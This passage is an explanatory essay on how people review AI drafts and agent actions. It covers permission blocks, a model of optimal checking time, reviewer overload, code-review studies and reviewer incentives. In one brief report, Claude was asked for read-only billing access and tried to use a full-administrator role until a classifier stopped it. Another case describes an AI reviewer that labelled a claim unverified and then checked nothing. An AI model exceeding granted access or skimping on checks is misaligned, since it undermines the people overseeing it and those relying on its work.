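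People tend to choose soft blocks even when hard ones are available. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group of 35 first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

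Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which participants had personally approved. The group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, while people who had no standing rules and decided on every action blocked 60%. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. Some approvals may have been sensible, as everyone in the group who was asked was happy for the assistant to call the airport about the flight. But the "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, while "ask" stopped only a third of those it sent back to the user.

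A hard block also stops work that should go ahead. In a second trial, a team that largely overlapped with Strom's tested a near-hard block on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians didn't reorder the drug after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The block had fired 194 times, so it delayed about one needed treatment for every 21 prescriptions it prevented beyond the control group's rate.

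A hard block in another hospital study caused no such trouble. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a block on unnecessary tests for a gut infection. The block reduced testing, and staff reported no harm from delayed tests. Both blocks changed what doctors did, but a patient can need a wrongly blocked drug much more urgently than a wrongly blocked test.

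A designer can estimate whether a block is worth having. Suppose a faulty item creates 600 minutes of work if it escapes and 10 if the block catches it, while blocking a sound item wastes 60 minutes. Compared with letting everything through, the block saves time if more than about one in eleven of the items it stops are faulty. If fewer are, holding the items for a person to check is better.

Even a good block needs a way to make exceptions, and using it should take more than a click. Claude Code's classifier never approves sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, so a user with a good reason to do so has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. In a payments department, a manager outside the team could release blocked items, and someone could be on call for urgent ones.

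### How long to check

Once an item reaches a person, they have to decide how long to spend on it. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo treats checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy developed in the 1940s. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains one defect that matters, and a reviewer who looks for it takes κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

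1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

If κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of defects within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen, finding fewer in each minute than in the one before.

A defect that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes, whoever ends up spending them. Finding a defect therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding one is about *q*/κ, so that minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile only if this is more than the minute it takes, which happens when *q* is above

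break-even error rate = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Lijo's example has κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute would save less than a minute, which gives

best checking time = κ × ln(*q* / break-even error rate)

| Share of drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escape rate |
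|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

The escape rate is the same in the first three rows. In this model, a better AI system shortens checking but doesn't lower the escape rate until the system is so good that nobody should check its drafts at all. The reviewer stops when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute, and that level of risk depends on the costs, not on how likely the draft was to be faulty at the start. A draft that is more likely to be faulty takes longer to reach that level. With 10,000 drafts, reducing the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 1% would cut checking from about 1,480 hours to 138, but 85 faulty drafts would go out in both cases.

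The third row also shows that a high miss rate doesn't always mean the reviewer is careless. If the costs are correct, a reviewer who spends 50 seconds on each draft and misses 85% of the defects is doing the right thing.

### Making errors cheaper to find

Reducing κ, the time it takes to find a defect, can reduce the number of defects that escape. Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty and a better screen halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate falls to 0.42%, so half as many defects escape, and the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. Halving the AI system's error rate instead would cut the best checking time slightly further, to 5.4 minutes, but as many defects would escape as before. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, halving κ would raise the best checking time from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a longer check would become worthwhile.

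Hossain's user study gives some idea of what a better screen can do. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
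| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen placed a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" above the buttons and linked it to the events that supported it, without giving a verdict. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which also more than doubled the time people took. Rearranging the facts saved about five seconds and seems to have prevented some mistakes, but the interval around the adjusted 7.9-point reduction runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people using each of the last two screens approved seven of 30 such actions.

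Checking time also limits how much time an AI system can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes. If experts had to review everything at that speed, even an AI system that produced perfect work instantly would make them at most 3.7 times faster.

People may stop checking altogether if it takes too much effort. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper on readers of scientific work, readers can verify what they read, trust it or ignore it. Once verifying takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best option, and readers either trust the work or ignore it. Someone who wants an AI draft could also do the job by hand. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the worker chooses both whether to delegate and how hard to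 verify, and redoes the task after finding an error. If reviewing a draft takes nearly as long as writing it, there may be little reason to ask for one.

### When the reviewer expects too few errors

Reviewers have to guess the error rate, and in Lijo's model guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. If 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes that 1% are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs. But ten times as many defects escape, and once those are counted, the organisation is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. A reviewer whose estimate is ten times too high wastes about seven minutes. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore assume that the drafts are worse than they look.

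Lijo tested this in the experiment mentioned in the previous section. The reviewer was an AI model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) that was told the error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. Each draft was a one-page brief with nine figures. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

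When given the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through in 40 briefs. When given the false rate, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. All the errors it missed were in briefs where it hadn't looked up a line that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure.

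Telling the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it labelled the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Leaving out a supplier's accuracy claim may therefore be safer than adding a disclaimer, at least for AI reviewers.

A person might behave differently, particularly without a list of penalties for errors. The closest human evidence Lijo discusses is an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it were right only 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. This fits the idea that they trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may just have had little reason to care about a wrong answer in an experiment.

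### Which results survive

The exact figures depend on the simple assumptions that each draft has at most one important defect, that the chance of finding it follows the curve above, and that the reviewer sets a checking time in advance and sticks to it. Lijo relaxes several of these assumptions, and some conclusions hold up better than others.

| Conclusion | What happens under other assumptions |
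|---|---|
| Time spent checking limits the time saved | Holds however reviewers find defects |
| A reviewer who expects too few errors checks less and lets more through, or at best does no worse | Holds for any detection curve, and the AI reviewer behaved this way |
| Below some error rate, checking doesn't pay | The rate depends on the curve, and a quick glance may still pay if some errors are obvious |
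| A better AI system leaves the escape rate unchanged | Only approximate, and false if a full check catches everything |
| Checking time falls gradually as drafts improve | The formula fails for other curves, and the AI reviewer usually checked everything or nothing |

The fourth conclusion can be wrong in either direction. If reviewers stop at the first defect they find, the error escape rate rises slightly as drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 0.84% when 2% are. In the experiment, nine lookups covered every figure, so a thorough reviewer could reduce the escape rate to zero.

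The model also assumes that κ stays the same as errors become rarer. The research on rare targets suggests that people may look less carefully when they seldom find anything. If that doubled κ from 5 minutes to 10, the break-even rate would double to 1.7%, and more errors could escape after the AI system improved than before.

Repairs can also go wrong, although the model assumes they don't. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes an AI system for financial questions that estimates how much of the correct answer a draft has missed, and leaves the draft alone if the estimate is below a break-even point. Human reviewers could also do damage by rewriting sound passages, which is a reason to ask them to name a specific fault before they edit.

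### Sorting payments, letters and code changes

The figures below are invented, except for the refusal letter, which uses Lijo's costs. Costs are given in minutes of staff time, at €1 a minute. The error rate covers only errors that the automatic tests can't catch. Those tests remove the easy errors, so each remaining error may take longer to find than a typical error in an unfiltered draft.

| Item | κ | *R* | *c* | Break-even rate | Assumed error rate | Best checking time |
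|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of €48,200 | 2 | 5 | 4,820 | 0.04% | 1% | 6 minutes |
| Payment of €60 | 2 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 1% | none |
| Letter refusing an insurance claim | 5 | 10 | 600 | 0.85% | 5% | 9 minutes |
| Appointment reminder | 1 | 2 | 22 | 5% | 1% | none |
| Code that deletes old customer records | 20 | 30 | 6,030 | 0.33% | 5% | 54 minutes |
| New wording on an internal web page | 2 | 5 | 15 | 20% | 5% | none |

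For **payments**, software can compare the amount with the invoice, look for duplicates and enforce an upper limit. It should also block any payment to an account that isn't on file until someone has called the supplier on a number the company already had. A person then reads the large payments to check what the software can't, such as whether the goods arrived. The cost of €4,820 assumes that the company fails to recover one in ten mistaken payments. A firm that couldn't survive losing €48,200 should check for longer than the model's estimate, which is based only on the average loss. Small payments can go out unread if someone reconciles them with the bank statement the next morning and examines a sample.

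**Customer letters** are harder to sort by reversibility because nobody can unsend one, so the test is whether someone can undo the harm. A second message can correct a wrong appointment time if it arrives before the appointment, but a customer who believes a mistaken refusal may give up a valid claim. Software can block a letter if the name, address or balance differs from the customer's record, or if a refusal omits the paragraph on how to appeal. The reviewer of a refusal then has nine minutes to decide whether the reasons are right, with the relevant policy clause and the customer's evidence open beside the letter.

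Automatic tests can block a **code change** that breaks existing functions or contains a password. They can also compare the access a change requests with the access the task needs. In an internal case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before a classifier stopped it. Programmers can roll back most changes, so low-risk ones can go out once they pass the tests. This doesn't apply to changes that delete data or send it outside the company, because restoring the old code doesn't bring the data back. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

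The result for the refusal letter depends heavily on *c*. If *c*, the time lost to a wrong refusal, were 60 minutes instead of 600, the break-even rate would be 10% and nobody should read the letters. An insurer might well spend only an hour correcting its mistake while the customer spends weeks pursuing the claim, so the insurer has to decide whether *c* includes the customer's time.

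## Keeping the number of drafts within reviewers' capacity

A reviewer can spend nine minutes on each refusal letter only if few enough letters arrive. If an AI system produces more drafts than its reviewers have time for, the time they spend on each one depends on the length of the queue rather than on the best checking time.

### Three times the drafts, ten times the escapes

Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day to read 40 drafts, or nine minutes each, and 5% of the drafts contain a defect. On the detection curve from the previous section, with κ at five minutes, the reviewer catches about 83% of the defects. Two faulty drafts arrive on an average day and 0.33 get through, or one every three days.

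The company then triples the AI system's output to 120 drafts a day but gives the reviewer no more time. With three minutes per draft, the reviewer catches only 45% of the defects, so 3.3 of the six faulty drafts that arrive each day go out. That is ten times as many as before, because there are three times as many faulty drafts and each is more than three times as likely to get past the reviewer.

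The extra drafts may still be worth having. If an escaped defect takes ten hours to sort out, as assumed for refusal letters, the additional escapes create nearly 30 hours of work a day. That is about 22 minutes for each of the 80 extra drafts, so the company gains only if each one is worth more than that in staff time.

### A company that doubled its output per developer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar increase at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer merged into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% of changes carried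 the company's label for AI-written work.

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle on average. He et al. define a substantive review as one that includes a human-written comment, and a silent approval as an approval without one.

| Share of changes that received | Before the increase | By the end |
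|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| A silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did more substantive reviewing, even though the share of changes they commented on fell. For every 100 changes the company used to produce, it now produced 310, and the number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read grew by more than the number of changes did.

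The company kept up by letting more changes skip substantive review, not by reading faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell because of the skipped reviews. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

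#### Whether quality fell

The study's measures don't show a drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. AI-labelled changes got about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and were no less likely to get a human review. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

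This is evidence against the capacity example. With three times the drafts and 50% more reviewers, the example would give about seven times as many escapes, but the company's reverts rose at most about threefold. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors, or the AI-written code may have had fewer to begin with. Some silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading, since a conscientious person has less to write when an automated reviewer has already pointed out the simple mistakes.

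The measures can miss a lot, though. A change is reverted only if somebody notices the problem and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. A security hole that nobody has noticed leads to neither a revert nor a bug fix. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They also had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

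The comparison of comments has a different weakness. It sets AI-labelled changes against others from the same month, so it can't show whether both got less attention than a year earlier. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly. That seems right, so the case is much better evidence of the effect on reviewing than of the effect on software.

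### Other evidence from code review

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said easier. 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often.

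Some of the extra work came from the drafts themselves. More developers than not reported a rise in oversized changes, in code that was subtly wrong, and in authors who couldn't explain their own changes. Several interviewees used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly but no longer could, because they didn't know how closely the colleague had checked what the AI wrote. But respondents also said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, and 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and purpose. Fewer comments on details could therefore reflect a better use of reviewers' time. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

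Evidence from public code repositories conflicts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes by AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

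Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. But reviewers have less to say when they approve a sound change than when they ask for corrections, so the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

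Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. They also found that their results could reverse under another reasonable definition. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

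The safest conclusion is that more AI output doesn't always lead to less review. Volunteers who maintain public projects can delay or refuse submissions, while the company that He and colleagues studied had told its engineers to merge twice as much. That difference may explain some of the disagreement between these studies, though none of them tested it.

### Workload and errors outside software

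Patent offices offer a closer test of what happens when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less competent, so the lost time is a plausible cause.

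*The Impact of Workload on Operational Risk* (Xu, Tan and Netessine, 2022) analysed 1,441 operational risk events over 16 months at a commercial bank in China. As workload increased, the error rate first fell and then rose. Xu and colleagues attribute the errors at high workload to employees juggling too many tasks, and those at low workload to employees taking risks to improve their performance.

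The study covers bank employees' errors in general, not errors that checkers missed, so it doesn't show how many drafts a reviewer should get. A salaried reviewer also has less reason than an employee with a sales target to seek extra business on a quiet day. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the lightest workload is the safest.

### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent's permission prompt may take only seconds to judge, but a long session can produce hundreds. Besides the 97% approval rate mentioned earlier, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

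In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always notice their habits changing.

Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 of an assistant's actions blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group, which had only ten decisions to make because an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions, blocked 54%. But the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions, so there was little fatigue for automatic approval to relieve.

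Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 or more prompts, which is better evidence of fatigue. But testers who got through that many may have been quicker to click from the start. Fewer requests probably help most in long sessions, though the evidence doesn't identify a safe number.

### What to do with 120 drafts

The reviewer with 360 minutes and 120 drafts has several options. The table uses the same detection curve and the same 5% defect rate.

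| Response | Faulty drafts released per day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 120 for three minutes each | 3.3 | Ten times the original escapes |
| Read 40 at random and release 80 unread | 4.3 | Every defect in the 80 gets out |
| Read the riskiest 40, which contain 80% of the defects, and release the rest | 2.0 | Someone has to know which are riskiest |
| Read 40 and hold 80 | 0.33 | The queue grows by 80 a day |
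| Accept only 40 drafts a day | 0.33 | 80 tasks wait, or staff do them another way |
| Add two reviewers | 1.0 | 720 more minutes of reading |
| Remove 60% of the defects automatically, then read all 120 for three minutes | 1.3 | False alarms take up time |

#### Reading a sample

If all the drafts are equally risky, reading 40 properly and releasing the rest unread is worse than spreading the time evenly across all of them. A reviewer catches 45% of a draft's defects in the first three minutes but only another 38% in the next six. The reviewer therefore catches more defects by spending three minutes on each of 80 unread drafts than by spending another six minutes on each of 40 drafts already read for three.

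Reading only some of the drafts can still work better than spreading the time evenly over all of them. If drafts are ranked by risk, reading only the riskiest 40 is better once those 40 contain more than about 54% of the defects. Reading fewer drafts can also be better when each one takes time to start. If the reviewer needs two minutes to open the file and understand the case before finding anything, spreading the time evenly lets 4.9 faulty drafts through, while reading 40 at random lets 4.5 through.

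#### Holding the excess

Holding the other 80 drafts avoids the extra escapes, because no draft goes out until the reviewer has spent nine minutes on it. This works well for an occasional busy day. If 30 drafts arrive on a normal day, the reviewer has time for ten more and can clear a backlog of 80 in eight days.

If 120 drafts arrive every day and reviewers can read 40, 1,600 are waiting after 20 working days, and reading those would take another 40 days. By then many of the payments will be overdue, and managers will be under pressure to let drafts through unread. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of reviewers said they felt pressure to work faster more often than before, while 13% said they felt it less often. A manager who plans to hold drafts therefore needs to decide in advance what happens when the queue reaches a certain length.

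#### Adding reviewers

With two more reviewers, each draft gets nine minutes again and one faulty draft a day goes out. That number has tripled along with the volume, rather than increasing tenfold. Using the refusal letter's times, the 720 minutes of extra reading save about 1,360 minutes of later work, so the new reviewers are worth adding.

Some of the extra time may come from people the organisation already employs. Xu and colleagues estimate that the Chinese bank could cut its operational risk events by 3.2% to 10% if it let staff move between branches or lines of business each quarter. They calculated this from the bank's data rather than testing it in a trial. A reviewer who moves to unfamiliar work may also take longer to find each defect.

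#### Adding automated review

An automated check that removes 60% of the defects before anyone reads the drafts cuts escapes from 3.3 a day to 1.3. To get back to 0.33, it would have to remove 90%. Both figures assume that reviewers find the remaining defects as easily as those the check removed and spend no time on false alarms.

Newman and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to try AI. But 78% of respondents said AI had made their reviews better, and 68% said it had made them faster. These findings are compatible because a tool can help with each review without making up for a tripling in the number of reviews.

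Automation may help more where it replaces very weak human checking. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for seriously harmful actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those where the classifier approved them. Users chose their approval mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the company's controlled test.

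### Limits on what comes in

Accepting only 40 drafts a day has the same effect on escapes as holding the other 80, but avoids a growing queue. An organisation that runs its own AI system can set it to stop drafting whenever reviewers already have a day's worth of drafts to read.

The problem is harder for patent offices, courts and journals, because anyone may submit work to them. The preprint server arXiv now accepts only two submissions a month from each person. Naito proposes a more elaborate limit, designed to work without anyone judging whether a submission is good. Naito reasons that a person screening submissions for quality would use up the reviewing time the limit is supposed to protect, while an AI screener could make the same sort of errors as the submissions.

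#### How the proposal works

Naito starts from a simple condition:

number of submissions × reviewing time for each ≤ reviewers' available time

Limiting only the number of submissions gives people a reason to make each one bigger. Naito therefore scores submissions on features a program can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. The program divides each count by the median for past applications, treats any ratio below one as one, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims, three times the median number of pages and fewer references than the median scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

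Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Submissions with a high score, or from someone who has used up an allowance, must first go through a step that takes up the submitter's time. Naito gives the example of waiting several hours at an office that checks identity documents, but only to show that such a step is possible. Naito doesn't recommend it, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

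The institution also caps the total hours that reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week. If a submission takes longer than its score suggested, reviewers can finish fewer that week rather than rush. The cap protects the quality of each review but doesn't stop the queue from growing, so the institution still has to adjust the allowance or the waiting time until submissions arrive no faster than reviewers can finish them.

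#### Whether it would work

Naito argues that adding reviewers only delays the problem, because submissions can grow by a percentage each year while hiring adds a roughly fixed number of people. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. This conclusion depends on growth continuing, and a company whose AI output triples once and then levels off can hire enough people.

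In Naito's simulations, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone, and did better in 91% of runs. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the simulations use assumed figures for how well the score would work and how long people would take to learn to get around it. If they learned in less than about six years, the scheme lost its advantage in most runs.

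Past limits on patent applications suggest that people would adapt to a limit on drafts. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but not effectively for length, descriptions have been getting longer for two decades. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

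A company that reviews its own AI drafts has less need to ignore their content, because it already knows which are large payments and which are appointment reminders. A score based on length would send a long, harmless web page to the slow route and let a short, wrongful refusal letter straight through. Sorting by risk, as in the previous section, is a better way to choose which drafts people should review.

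The cap on hours and the personal allowance would still be useful. A sales team that may submit only 40 drafts a day has to decide which 40 are worth checking, instead of leaving that choice to a reviewer with three minutes for each. The allowance should be set in minutes of reviewing time, because a team limited by number of drafts may put three letters into one file. With a limit in minutes, the team could submit more drafts by making them quicker to review. Newman and colleagues, for example, recommend that programmers get an AI review and deal with its comments before asking a colleague to look.

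Any limit also needs to cover every way to send a draft. If the limit is 40 letters, a sales team with an urgent 41st can bypass review by pasting it into an ordinary email. Similarly, a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts turned off.

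## Giving reviewers reasons to look and power to refuse

A reviewer who gets only 40 drafts a day has nine minutes for each, but might not use that time to check them. An insurer that loses ten hours to every wrongful refusal letter wants the letters read carefully, but the reviewer may lose nothing by skimming them.

### What checking costs the reviewer

Checking a refusal letter takes the reviewer nine minutes while other letters wait. If they find a mistake, they have to explain it, send the letter back and perhaps argue with a colleague who promised the customer an answer by Friday. A letter that never goes out causes no complaint, so the reviewer seldom gets credit for stopping it. If they miss the mistake, the customer may take weeks to appeal, the complaints department then sorts it out, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

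Approving the letter unread is often the easiest choice for the reviewer, even when it costs the insurer the most. Social loafing makes this worse when several people share a check, but a reviewer working alone can have the same reasons not to look.

### When the reviewer bears only part of the cost

The checking model in *Counting the Bandages* assumes that the reviewer weighs the full loss from an escaped error, although Lijo notes that someone else often bears it. The arithmetic that follows extends the model but is not from Lijo's paper, and nobody has tested it on reviewers.

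Suppose the reviewer bears only a fraction *f* of the cost *c* of an escaped error, but all of the time spent on checking (κ on average to find a defect) and on repairs (*R*). Finding a defect then saves the reviewer *fc* − *R* minutes instead of *c* − *R*, which gives

reviewer's break-even error rate = κ / (*fc* − *R*)

With the refusal letter's figures (κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600) and 5% of drafts faulty, a self-interested reviewer would behave like this:

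| Share of the cost the reviewer bears | Break-even error rate | Time spent on each draft | Faulty drafts released per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85% | 8.9 minutes | 85 |
| Half | 1.7% | 5.3 minutes | 172 |
| A quarter | 3.6% | 1.7 minutes | 357 |
| A tenth | 10% | none | 500 |

A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss from a missed error won't check drafts with an error rate between 0.85% and 10%, although all of these are worth checking. At an error rate of 5%, the organisation loses about 16 minutes per draft, even after subtracting the reading time saved. If the reviewer bears a fortieth of the loss, the break-even error rate reaches 100%, so the reviewer gains nothing by checking even if every draft is faulty.

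Training wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer in the last row may already know exactly how often the AI system is wrong and be good at finding its mistakes. But they behave like someone who underestimates the error rate nearly twelvefold, so a manager who sees only the approvals could easily mistake poor incentives for too much trust in AI.

The fraction matters because the reviewer counts their own minutes in full. But a salaried reviewer who has two hours set aside for checking, and nothing else to do in them, may care little about either the firm's ten hours or reading for another five minutes. If they discount both to a tenth, the discounts cancel out and the break-even rate returns to 0.85%. A daily target has the opposite effect because it makes the reviewer's time feel scarcer. If it makes each minute count for twice as much, a reviewer who bears half the loss from an error will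 behave like one who bears a quarter.

### Holding reviewers accountable

The obvious way to raise *f* is to hold reviewers accountable for what they approve. Psychologists have tested this on people using automated aids that sometimes fail.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to mention, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted. Students with the aid still scored higher overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with about 84 for those without it.

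Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that the effect of accountability depended on what people were accountable for. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, didn't have the same benefit. A company that holds reviewers accountable for clearing the queue on time shouldn't expect that to help them catch more errors.

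Experiments with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. Making pilots accountable may also have had little effect because they already felt responsible for the aircraft.

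#### Refusing to be on the safe side

Too much blame can also lead reviewers to refuse sound drafts. Suppose an organisation loses 60 minutes when a reviewer sends back a letter and 600 when a faulty one is released. It benefits from sending back only letters with more than a 10% chance of a fault. But if the reviewer is blamed for the full 600 minutes and can refuse a letter with a five-minute email, they do better to refuse any letter with more than a 0.8% chance of a fault. They would then send back letters with a 1% chance of a fault, about 99 in 100 of which are sound.

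The opposite happens if the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss from a mistake but all of the 60 minutes a refusal takes. They then have no reason to refuse even a letter they know is wrong. Raising the penalty for misses without considering the burden a refusal puts on the reviewer can therefore replace one problem with another.

Reviewers may be especially defensive about AI drafts, because they could justify approving a trusted colleague's mistake more easily than approving a chatbot's. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for their errors. They hypothesise that people who are more accountable dwell on an algorithm's imperfections, so a high but imperfect accuracy rate does less to encourage them to rely on it.

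#### Judging the check or the result

A manager who judges reviewers only by the errors they let through will often reward luck. If 1% of draft letters are faulty, someone who approves 40 without reading them has a 67% chance of releasing no errors. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who spends the optimal amount of time checking each letter still misses 17% of the faulty ones, so some errors will get through even when the reviewer has checked well.

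A manager can judge reviewers on the check itself by asking whether they opened the customer's evidence, wrote down their own answer before reading the draft's, and gave a reason for their decision. This protects reviewers who checked properly but were unlucky, so they have less reason to refuse drafts just to avoid blame. However, people can learn to fill in the record without doing the work, so the manager also needs some evidence of which errors each reviewer finds.

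### Loans that need a second approval

Many banks require a second employee to approve a loan officer's work. Two studies of this arrangement in practice reached very different conclusions.

#### Mortgages at a European bank

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) analysed about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval. The dividing line depended on the applicant's credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. In May 2009 the bank moved the line, so Berg could compare similar loans on either side of it and loans of the same kind before and after the change.

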